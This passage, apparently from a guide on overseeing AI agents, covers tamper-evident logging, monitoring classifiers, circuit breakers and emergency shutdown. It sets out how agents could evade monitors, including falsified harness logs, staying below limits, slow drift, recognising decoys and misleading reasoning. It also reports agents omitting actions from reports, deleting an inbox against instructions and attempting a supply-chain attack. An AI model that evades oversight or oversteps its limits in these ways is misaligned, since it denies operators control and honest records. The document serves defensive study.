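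The other proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday and has six today. The program supplies *ef*, the combined hash of the two new entries. The auditor combines yesterday's root with *ef*, and if the result is today's root, the first four entries are unchanged. When yesterday's log ended partway through a block, the program has to supply a few more hashes, but the proof stays short.

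In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach developed this second proof and measured the resources such a log requires. They replayed four million events from their department's servers twenty times to make a log of 80 million. A proof of presence took about 3,100 bytes, while a chain would have needed 800 megabytes. The program handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 83 per cent of the work was signing. With the signing done elsewhere, the rate rose to 10,500. The original servers had produced about ten events a second. Storage was the larger burden, because the tree added 13.6 gigabytes to 14 gigabytes of events, or about 170 bytes per event.

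These proofs protect the log only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log operator who knows nobody will check a particular root is free to tamper with the entries beneath it.

### Missing endings and conflicting versions

A dishonest operator can also cut off the end of a log. If the agent deletes the last ten entries, the remaining chain is still valid, and a reader who has never seen a later root cannot tell that anything is missing. Sending witnesses the root and the number of entries on a fixed schedule, even when nothing has happened, makes such deletions detectable. A missing message then raises an alarm, although the cause will sometimes be a network fault. If messages go out every minute, the agent can remove at most about a minute of history without contradicting a witness.

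An operator can also show different logs to different readers. It might give the bank a version that includes the $5,000 payment and the auditor a version without it. Each version is consistent, and each reader receives valid proofs that entries are only being added. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ten such splits. They detected none by examining one log, but detected all ten once the recorder had published its roots in one public place. Readers can also exchange the signed roots they receive, a practice called gossip. Two different roots signed by the same operator for the same number of entries are evidence of misconduct that readers can show to anyone.

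### Certificate Transparency

The largest deployment of hash-tree logs protects the web. When a browser connects to a bank's site, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that a particular public key belongs to that site. A dishonest or hacked authority could issue a false certificate and use it against a few people without anyone else finding out. Certificate Transparency, which a team led by Google introduced in 2013, requires authorities to submit their certificates to public logs. The log operator returns a signed receipt, and browsers now generally reject certificates without one, according to Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025).

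MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* counts more than 18 billion certificates since 2013. Aas (2025) explains in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, was paying nearly a million dollars a year to run its older logs. Each held 7 to 10 terabytes for six months of certificates. Let's Encrypt has since moved to a design that stores the tree as ordinary files. The designer runs such a log on a single server and estimates its cost at about $10,000 a year. MerkleMap disputes that the old design had to be so expensive, and says it keeps the whole history in one database for far less.

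A receipt is only a promise to include the certificate in the log. An operator who cooperates with a dishonest authority can sign the receipt and then leave the certificate out of every version of the log. In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz and Künnemann (2026) used automated proof software to determine when the system can identify whoever is responsible for a false certificate. Ordinary Certificate Transparency can do so only if the log is honest. Auditing the receipts removes that condition, but gossip does not, partly because comparing roots cannot reveal an entry that is missing from every version. For users who have opted in, Chrome sends some receipts to a monitor at Google, which checks that the logs contain the certificates. No major browser asks a log directly for proof that it contains a certificate, partly because the request would reveal which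 sites the user visits.

The system has exposed real misconduct, including false certificates from the security company Symantec, but misconduct can go unnoticed when nobody reads the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, an authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them, according to its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). The company runs Certificate Transparency logs and sells alerts based on them. "We failed three times," it said, as iTnews reported in *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. Its alert system did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and even if it had, too many routine alerts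 would have hidden the unusual ones. Anyone who keeps a log of an agent's actions will face the same problem, because most entries will be routine.

### What to record about an agent

An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared the two in 5,115 sessions and found that the agents' reports mentioned only 9.4 per cent of the actions they had taken. Much of this omission is ordinary summarising, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. But an investigator with only the report would know nothing about most of the session.

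*Auditable Agents* (2026) recommends recording every action that a rule might cover, such as tool use, requests to outside services, file changes, database queries, approvals and the handing of tasks to other agents. The details matter as much as the event. A line that reads "payment made" does not help much without the amount and the recipient. For each payment, Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder would store:

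- the payment that the agent proposed;
- the rules that the system checked, and the result;
- the person who approved it, and what that person saw;
- the command that actually ran;
- the outcome, such as the bank's reply;
- the documents the agent had used, such as the invoice;
- the versions of the agent and its tools;
- any other agent that requested the payment, and the authority it passed on.

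The record leaves out the model's written reasoning because that reasoning varies between models and can contain private information, and because the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Leaving it out makes the record easier to share, but investigators lose a possible clue to why the agent acted as it did.

Records of human approval need particular care. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm says that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window. The firm's policy requires a separate server to record an approval that names the recipient and the attachment, but that server has none. The log entry shows only that the agent's own software recorded a confirmation. Even an approval recorded on the server would not show that the person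 understood the request.

### Why the log needs a second writer

The program that runs an agent, often called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, altered a harness so that it falsified its own log during 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness hash-chained each log, and all 28 chains correctly passed verification, because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

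A harness can leave gaps in its record even when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool request at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply without recording either the reply or the rejection. This and a similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs in one set, and nothing in the logs showed that anything was missing. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

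Zhao and colleagues prove that better cryptography can't solve this. Suppose an auditor has only the agent's log, and every email in it complies with the rules. The agent may have sent only those emails, or it may also have sent a forbidden one without logging it. The log would be the same in both cases, with the same valid hashes and signatures, so no analysis of it can establish that the agent complied.

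A second record, from a program the agent does not control, can distinguish the two histories. Dai and colleagues placed one recorder between the harness and the model and another on the computer where the agent worked, then compared their records with the harness's log. Anything missing from the log was an omission, and anything found only in the log was an invention or a change. With all the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

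Careful reading did much worse. On a different set of logs, a majority of human readers noticed 37 per cent of alterations. The best AI reader noticed about half, excluding a model that also flagged 42 per cent of the unaltered logs.

The outside record can also contain false information. In one test, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model saw the result, so the recorder between them copied the false pass. The recorder on the computer had noted the test program's real exit code (the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded), which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. An attacker who knew the comparison rules also got past them by repeating genuine sentences in the wrong place. This worked in all 35 attempts until the researchers changed one line of the rules. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results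 are weak evidence about agents that work for days.

For the payment agent, the bank is a natural second writer. Each day, the company can check that the bank's statement and the agent's log list the same transfers. This would miss a payment from an account that nobody thought to check. The second writer therefore works best on the only path to an action, where a reference monitor should be anyway. *Tamper-Proof Artificial Intelligence (AI) Decision Chains* (Kulkarni, D K and Priya R) proposes a stricter version that withholds each AI output until the system has created its log entry, so that the system can't release an output and then fail to record it.

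### Delay and storage

Tamper-evident logging adds very little delay compared with the rest of an agent's work. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests on artificial data, a typical event took 48 microseconds to record, compared with 20 for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because it completed a batch and the recorder then had to build a tree and sign its root. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that its hash-chained log was 93 times slower than appending to a list in memory, but still recorded about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. A single step by an AI model often takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

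Storage is also manageable. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for the plain log. An agent that logged one event a second would produce about 16 gigabytes a year, though long documents would add to that. Dai and colleagues' outside record needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much space, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept each copy.

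### Where the copies go and how long to keep them

The program that signs the roots should run where the agent can't reach the private signing key, and copies of the roots should go to people who wouldn't help hide a change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log under the operator's own control still requires outsiders to trust the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient for a company's internal checks. Two companies that agree on an auditor in advance can send the roots to a shared log or a time-stamping service.

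They recommend a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain, when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. At the fees they assumed, publishing a root after every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At one event a second, an intruder could still rewrite up to 100 seconds of unpublished history. Publishing after every ten events would cut that to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheap network to about $23. The blockchain holds only the roots, so someone must also store the log itself.

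Logs are useful only if they are kept for longer than it takes to discover a problem. The first false certificate for 1.1.1.1 appeared about a year and a half before Cloudflare learned of it, and a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had none from that time to investigate. The law may also require a company to preserve records. But an agent's log can contain customers' names, messages and bank details, which the company may have to erase.

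Deleting an entry would normally break the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises agents' actions and avoids this problem by encrypting the sensitive contents and calculating the chain from their hashes. After the retention period, the operator erases the encrypted contents and records the erasure as a new entry. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that the agent requested something and whether the system allowed it. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets the operator remove whole entries, with a proof that each one was of a kind the operator was allowed to delete.

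Some systems erase data by destroying the key that decrypts it. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder, the program derives a separate key for each entry from a key for the whole batch. Destroying only an entry's key would not erase the entry, because anyone with the batch key could recalculate the entry's key.

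## Choosing what trips the breaker

A log that the agent cannot rewrite gives a circuit breaker reliable data, but someone still has to choose which measurement trips it and at what level. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework for loss-of-control incidents, although he suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than smaller ones. Most breakers for agents have to deal with smaller incidents, such as a wrong payment or a deleted database, which can look much like ordinary work.

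### What a breaker can measure

Counts and rates are the simplest signals. A program can check the number of transfers per minute almost instantly, and the agent's explanations make no difference to the result. But a count measures only volume. The payment agent could send $5,000 to a fraudster in one transfer without coming near a limit of twenty transfers.

A breaker can also count attempts to cross a boundary, such as requests for a website that the firewall blocks. The boundary blocks these attempts, so the breaker gets a warning before they do harm. Innocent mistakes also get blocked, so a breaker usually trips only after several blocked attempts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent stops and calls for a person after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Counting blocked attempts doesn't detect harm the agent does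 through permitted actions.

Decoys are fake passwords, files or accounts that no legitimate task needs. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on designing them, points out that a decoy password can raise an alarm when a thief tries to use it, even if nobody noticed the theft. Automated scanners can pick out generic decoys, which lack the naming habits and other local details of real passwords. An agent that has spent weeks reading a company's files might spot them too. Agents also touch things that a careful employee would leave alone. Anthropic describes one that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other passwords. It was trying to finish its task, but it could easily have tripped a decoy.

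Departures from usual behaviour are harder to define. Suppose the payment agent makes 40 transfers on an average day, with a standard deviation of 5, and the breaker trips above 55. If the daily totals follow a bell curve, an agent working normally will exceed 55 about one day in 740. A company with 1,000 such agents would get more than one false trip a day on average, and month-end surges in payments would cause more. If the breaker keeps updating its baseline, an agent can also avoid tripping it by changing slowly. An agent that made 2 per cent more transfers each week would be making nearly three times as many after a year (1.02⁵² ≈ 2.8).

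### A second model as judge

None of these signals can distinguish a $300 payment for paper from a $300 payment for something the company never ordered. That takes a judgement about what the user wanted, which a second AI model can make. In Claude Code's "auto mode", the agent can read files and edit its own project freely, but most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If that decision is to block, the classifier reasons through the action before making a final decision.

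Anthropic measured false trips on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, and missed trips on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial cases. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 per cent afterwards.

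The classifier receives the user's requests and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Anthropic also removed the results from the agent's tools, because a web page or file can contain hostile instructions. The classifier therefore has less context. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

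A monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning may catch a harmful plan whose individual steps look innocent, but only if the agent writes down what it is really doing. Anthropic considers the two kinds of monitor complementary.

### Signals inside the model

To generate its next word, a language model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers called representations. If these differ reliably between harmful and harmless text, a breaker can trip based on them and depend less on the agent's own account of what it is doing. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried two ways of doing this in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*.

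The better-known one is a training method that they called "circuit breakers". It uses one set of harmful responses and another of ordinary conversations. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to reduce two penalties:

- On harmful text, the penalty is the cosine similarity between the two copies' representations, or zero if that is negative. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
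- On ordinary text, the penalty is the distance between the two copies' representations.

Suppose the original model represents a harmful sentence as (1, 0). If the new copy represents it as (0.6, 0.8), the similarity and the penalty are both 0.6. At (0, 1), both are zero. Training starts with all the weight on the penalty for harmful text and ends with equal weight on both penalties. When the trained model begins a harmful response, its representations no longer support finishing that response, and the model tends to produce nonsense or a refusal.

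In the original experiments, the average success rate across ten kinds of test, most of them attacks, fell from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent on a Mistral model and from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent on a Llama 3 model. Scores on standard ability tests fell by less than 1 per cent. When Zou and colleagues applied the method to an agent, its compliance with requests for harmful actions fell by 83 to 84 per cent.

The method has not held up well against attackers who adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested it and eleven other defences and found that none was robust to such attackers. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found that 54.2 per cent of attacks spread over a longer conversation succeeded. The 3.8 per cent figure came from single exchanges.

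Despite its name, this training method is not a circuit breaker in the sense used here, because it does not measure anything while the model runs or raise an alarm. Zou and colleagues also tried a method that is closer to one, in which a small classifier, or probe, reads the model's representations as it writes and halts the response if any part looks harmful. On a narrower set of tests with Llama 3, the best probe cut the success rate of attacks from 32.6 to 6.8 per cent, while the training method cut it to 3.1 per cent. The attackers did not know about the probe, which made their attacks easier to detect. With either method, the share of ordinary requests that the model refused rose from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent.

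The signals compare roughly as follows:

| Signal | Speed | Main cost | How a dishonest agent could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and rates | Immediate | Very little | Stay just below the limit |
| Boundary attempts | Immediate | Writing the rules | Do harm by a permitted route |
| Decoys | Immediate on contact | Making them convincing | Recognise them |
| Unusual behaviour | Minutes to days | Collecting a history | Change slowly |
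| Second model reading actions | Often seconds | Running another model | Make harm look authorised |
| Second model reading reasoning | Often seconds | Running another model | Write misleading reasoning |
| Signals inside the model | As the model writes | Access to the model's internals | Find harmful behaviour that the probe does not recognise |

### The false-alarm arithmetic

Dangerous sessions are rare, so even a low false-trip rate can overwhelm an operator. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, of which ten are dangerous. Its detector catches 99 per cent of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones:

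10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 true alarms

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Raising the catch rate to 100 per cent would barely change this. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to one in 100,000. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low, the company would need about 300,000 harmless test sessions in a row without a false alarm.

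A second check can help a lot. The reasoning step in Claude Code dismissed about 95 per cent of the quick filter's false alarms, but also about 11 per cent of its true ones. If a second check did equally well here, it would leave about 47 false alarms and nine true ones, so roughly one alarm in six would be real.

A less sensitive detector can also be more useful. A decoy that caught half of the dangerous sessions but tripped falsely once in a million sessions would produce five true alarms and one false alarm a day.

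### Stopping automatically or paging a person

If every alarm from the original detector stopped a session, the company would stop about 100 harmless sessions for each dangerous one. That is worthwhile only if stopping a dangerous session prevents, on average, more than 100 times the harm that stopping a harmless one causes. Delaying a large bank transfer for a minute would probably meet this condition, but shutting down a hospital's computers might not.

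False trips also build up over a long task. At Claude Code's rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent that takes 200 checked actions has a 55 per cent chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. Claude Code therefore blocks only the single action and lets the agent look for a safer way. This limits the disruption from a false trip but gives a misbehaving agent more attempts. If the classifier has a 17 per cent chance of missing each dangerous action, an agent that tries three has a 43 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

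Paging a person for each of the 1,010 daily alarms would take 84 hours of work a day, at five minutes per alarm. The reviewers would find nothing wrong in 99 per cent of them, and people who expect to find nothing tend to stop looking. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one routine approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. They caught only six commands that the classifier had allowed.

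Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own code. The result is also weak evidence of how a trained engineer would respond to a rare alarm. But Claude Code's real users approve 97 per cent of such requests, while they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude shows them for approval. This suggests that people are better at reviewing a few large decisions than many small ones. An operator could therefore let the breaker act alone where a pause does little harm, and page a person only about alarms that a second check confirms.

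### Voting between sensors

Engineers who want to reduce both false and missed trips often use several sensors and let them vote. Suppose each of three channels misses a real danger 1 per cent of the time, and the breaker trips when any two detect it. The breaker fails only if at least two channels miss the danger together:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent

The same calculation applies to false trips. If each channel also trips falsely 1 per cent of the time, the choice of voting rule has these effects:

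| Rule | Missed trips | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 3% | 0.0001% |

These figures assume that the channels fail independently. If each channel misses 1 per cent of dangers, and a tenth of those misses have a cause that disables all three channels at once, a two-of-three breaker misses at least 0.1 per cent. Separate failures bring the total to about 0.12 per cent, and adding more channels of the same kind cannot bring it below 0.1. Shared causes also limit how far voting can reduce false trips, since a power surge that makes every sensor report danger will trip the breaker under any voting rule.

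In reactor shutdown systems, failures with a shared cause account for nearly all of the remaining risk. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) analysed the shutdown system in Westinghouse reactors. In a typical plant, four channels measure the pressure in the cooling system, and two must read too high to trigger a shutdown. The channels send signals to two separate sets of electronics, each of which opens its own breaker. Opening either breaker cuts the power that holds up the control rods, so they drop into the core.

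Using operating records from 1984 to 1995, Eide and colleagues estimated that automatic shutdown would fail about once in 45,000 demands. Shared causes made up about 95 per cent of that risk, and nearly half of the total came from one pair of circuit cards, one in each set of electronics. In 1989 maintenance work had disabled both cards at a plant, though staff found the fault before restarting the reactor. NRC's *Reliability Study* of reactors from another manufacturer, Combustion Engineering, put the share from common causes at about 99 per cent. (The NRC is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.)

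A manual shutdown button reduced the Westinghouse failure estimate by about 75 per cent, mainly because its signal bypasses the two cards. In one Combustion Engineering design, the button reduced the estimate by only 13 per cent. A backup is most valuable when it does not use the parts most likely to fail. The NRC has long dealt with shared failures partly through diversity, using different kinds of equipment for the same job.

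Diversity is harder to achieve in software because every copy of a program has the same bugs. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts a standard way of estimating shared failures to the software in digital control systems. Three copies of one AI classifier are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so running three is little better than running one. Models from different companies may differ more, but they were trained on much of the same text. An operator can measure the overlap by giving three classifiers the same dangerous cases and counting how often two or more miss the same one.

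Voting works best when the channels measure the same thing. If a breaker needed two out of three signals from a transfer count, a decoy and a classifier, it could fail to trip on a burst of payments that touched no decoy and looked authorised to the classifier. Reactor designers avoid this by using voting only among sensors of the same kind and letting any one kind shut the reactor down, so high neutron readings trip it even if the pressure is normal.

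### Trip points in stock markets

Stock exchanges have been adjusting their trip points since the 1980s. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of US exchanges and advisers from trading firms, covers this history. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones share index fell 22.6 per cent. In response, the exchanges introduced a breaker that halted trading when the index fell 250 points, and again at 400.

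The exchanges later raised the limits to 350 and 550 points, but share prices rose too, so each point became a smaller percentage of the index. The breaker first tripped in October 1997, when 350 points was a fall of only 4.5 per cent. The second limit closed the market for the day 24 minutes after trading had resumed. The exchanges judged these to be false trips and changed the limits to 10, 20 and 30 per cent. In May 2010 the index fell about 9 per cent and rebounded within minutes without tripping the breaker, and the exchanges concluded that the new limits were too high.

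The present limits, adopted in 2012, are falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500, a broader index, from the previous day's close. The first two halt trading for 15 minutes, unless it is already 3:25 in the afternoon, and the third closes the market for the day. The breaker tripped four times as the pandemic spread in March 2020, each time at 7 per cent:

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
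|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Trading in more than 9,000 securities stopped on time. At CME, a separate exchange for futures contracts, staff had to impose the halt by hand after hearing of it on a conference call. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in that time. An operator with linked AI systems could have the same problem if one breaker trips and staff must be told by phone to trip the others.

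The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market, because price swings subsided after trading resumed. The World Federation of Exchanges reached a similar conclusion in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Exchanges were heavily involved in both studies, and nobody can know how those four days would have gone without the halts.

### The magnet effect

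A breaker may also speed up the fall it is supposed to stop. Traders who expect trading to halt after a 7 per cent fall may hurry to sell at 6 per cent, pushing the price towards the threshold. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) attributes a theoretical model of this "magnet effect" to Subrahmanyam.

The best-known evidence for it comes from China. In January 2016 the country introduced a breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. The authorities withdrew it within days. Later that year a US advisory subcommittee cited evidence that selling in China had intensified near the 7 per cent limit, as traders tried to sell before the market closed. It recommended raising the first US threshold to about 10 per cent.

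*The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* also found in trading records that the longer a stock was hard to trade, the larger its largest volume of sell orders, which the paper interprets as a magnet effect. But heavy selling pushes a price towards a threshold, so it would appear there even without a magnet effect. The comparison in *Critical Market Crashes* has a similar weakness. France, Switzerland and Israel had strict breakers in 1987 and some of the largest losses, but they also differed from other countries in many other ways.

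The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect, in which a threshold draws prices towards it, at 7 or 13 per cent in March 2020. On 11 March the index fell by as much as 6.07 per cent, short of the 7 per cent threshold. On the four days when the breaker tripped, the index fell further after trading resumed, but the total fall never reached 13 per cent. This is some evidence against a magnet effect, but it covers only a few days. On 16 March the breaker tripped one second after the market opened, so there was almost no trading before the halt to study.

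All four of those halts lasted 15 minutes. Traders have more reason to rush if the next threshold will close the market for the day. China's second threshold did this, and it was only two percentage points beyond the first. The Working Group had no data on the 20 per cent limit, which closes the US market for the day. In 1997, when the US limits were also close together, many in the industry thought the prospect of an early close had added to the selling. The evidence therefore gives little reason to fear a short pause, but more reason to avoid setting the threshold for a long shutdown just beyond the one for a short pause.

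An AI agent that knows its trip point might behave like those traders. If the payment agent expects its account to freeze soon, it could make the largest payments first. Varying the trip point at random would make this harder to plan, but would also make the breaker harder for outsiders to check. Operators can also learn from near misses. According to the SEC, the US markets regulator, the exchanges are to review their breaker after market falls of 5 per cent, even if it has not tripped.

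## Limiting, isolating or stopping the system

When a breaker trips, it has to change what the agent can do. Switching the machine off is the most severe option and often breaks more than necessary. An operator could respond to trouble with the payment agent in six ways, from mildest to most severe:

| Response | What it leaves running | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent | Everything, at a lower rate | Deadlines |
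| Require approval | Reading, planning and any action that needs no approval | Work at night and at weekends |
| Withdraw credentials | The agent, and sessions that are already open | Other programs that share the credentials |
| Cut the network | Programs on the agent's own machine, which can still delete files | Remote monitoring and repair over the same connection |
| Halt the process | Programs the agent started separately and jobs it scheduled | Unsaved work and half-finished transactions |
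| Power down the hardware | Copies on other machines | Everything else on the machine, and evidence held in its memory |

Slowing the agent gives people time to investigate. Limiting it to one transfer a minute instead of twenty greatly reduces the harm it can do through many small payments, but not through a single large one.

An approval rule works only if something outside the agent enforces it. *AI doesn't think like a human* quotes Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI safety and alignment, who had told her personal agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting her inbox anyway, and she could not stop it from her phone. "I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she said. If the email service had required her approval for each deletion, the agent could not have deleted anything without her approval, even if it ignored her instruction.

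Withdrawing an agent's credentials may not end its access immediately. Many services give a program a temporary pass, called an access token, and accept it until it expires. If tokens last an hour, the agent may be able to keep making payments for up to an hour after the operator disables its password. Halting the agent's process does not cancel scripts it has already scheduled, so a script set for midnight will still run. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the operator can pause the whole machine, which stops those scripts too and preserves the memory for investigators.

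The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used several of these responses after it detected unauthorised activity by models on the internet. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute declared an incident, ended the tests and quarantined the affected environments. Later the same day, it disabled access to the models for all users. An operator who suspects that an agent is trying to get around its limits may want to skip the mild steps, since a slowdown could alert the agent and give it time to copy itself.

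Before letting a breaker act alone, the operator needs to know what else the action would disrupt. In September 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) proposed rating the risk of each defensive action and automating the least risky ones, which often involve advising a person rather than changing a system, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Dave Chismon of the NCSC said more research was needed to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk. For example, AI might analyse traffic logs to show that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect. Without that knowledge, an automatic network cut could disconnect customers as well as the agent.

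### The NCSC's advice of August 2026

On 20 August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice on running AI agents, which formal guidance will later replace. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the advice followed a government-backed assessment in July. Researchers had found that agents took actions involving real people or organisations 19 times across ten evaluation runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to attack an open-source software project through its supply chain. The attempt failed, and the researchers found no evidence of real-world harm.

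In *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, Turner quotes the NCSC's emergency rule that an organisation should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt its agents immediately. The NCSC adds that this may take more than stopping the agent's process, and it wants controls that also quickly restrict network access and cut communication between the agent and the model. Cutting off the model does not stop scripts that are already running, so the operator also needs to be able to restrict network access.

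The advice on isolation affects how much an emergency stop will break. Turner describes two scales:

- The network scale has four levels. It runs from unrestricted access to no external access, with the model hosted locally.
- The computing scale runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work, without isolation, to one on dedicated hardware.

Running the agent on dedicated hardware makes powering it down less disruptive, because nothing else shuts off with it. Hosting the model locally removes the need for an outside connection, but no outside provider can then cut the model off, so the organisation has to build its own off switch.

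The NCSC recommends denying all connections by default and permitting only those the task needs. Where this does not give enough control, a proxy (a program that relays the agent's traffic) can require a person's approval for anything outside the agreed limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency also wants organisations to separate the agent, its supporting equipment and the model where possible. It warns that agents may find flaws in the controls around them, which is a reason to use several layers of them.

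The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that expire as soon as practical. An operator can then withdraw one agent's access without locking out employees or other agents. A proxy can also add the credentials to the agent's requests, so that the operator can cut access in one place.

Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, thinks the best part of the advice is that an organisation should decide how much autonomy an agent needs before considering any technical control. If an agent only drafts payments for a person to send, the company never has to stop it from sending them. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are available to intervene. According to the NCSC, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said in a separate statement that relying on detection after an incident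 would not be enough.

### How much damage a delay allows

An operator can estimate in advance the most that an incident could cost:

loss ≤ *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃) + *A*

Here *r* is the highest rate of harm, and the three times are the delays in detecting the problem, deciding what to do and stopping the agent. *A* is the harm from actions already under way, such as transfers that the bank has accepted but not completed.

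Suppose a faulty agent loses $1,000 a minute. Staff notice after 20 minutes, spend 35 minutes finding someone with the authority to stop it, and take another 5 minutes to cut it off. Ignoring transfers already under way, the loss is:

$1,000 × (20 + 35 + 5) = $60,000

In this case, a faster cut-off could save at most $5,000, but giving an engineer standing permission to stop the agent could save up to $35,000. Operators should therefore measure the three delays separately in drills.

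The loss rate, *r*, has to be the highest that the agent can reach. If the agent loses $1,000 a minute for the first ten minutes and the rate then doubles every ten minutes, it loses $10,000 + $20,000 + $40,000 + $80,000 + $160,000 + $320,000, or $630,000, in the first hour. A limit on the number and size of transfers keeps *r* from growing. For some kinds of harm, a rate isn't useful. For example, an agent can publish a customer database in seconds, and stopping it a minute later recovers nothing, so the operator has to block that action in advance.

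### Caps for one agent and for many

A hard cap works even if nobody notices the problem. If the payment program blocks the agent from spending more than $5,000, the faulty agent reaches the cap in five minutes and the loss stays near $5,000 instead of growing to $60,000.

A careless implementation can let the total exceed the spending limit. Suppose the agent has spent $4,900 and requests ten payments of $100 at the same moment. If the program checks each payment against only the $4,900 already spent, it approves all ten and the total reaches $5,900. To prevent this, the program should subtract each approved payment from the allowance before considering the next.

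A company with a hundred such agents, each with its own $5,000 cap, can still lose $500,000. If all the agents fail together, they lose $100,000 a minute and reach their caps in five minutes. Agents that use the same model and instructions could easily fail together, because the same faulty update can mislead them all. A joint cap of $20,000 would stop the payments after 12 seconds. The company should keep the individual caps as well, or one faulty agent could use up the joint cap and halt the other 99.

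The company needs a joint cap wherever separate limits can add up to more harm than it can accept:

- **Shared money or equipment.** All agents that draw on one bank account need a common limit.
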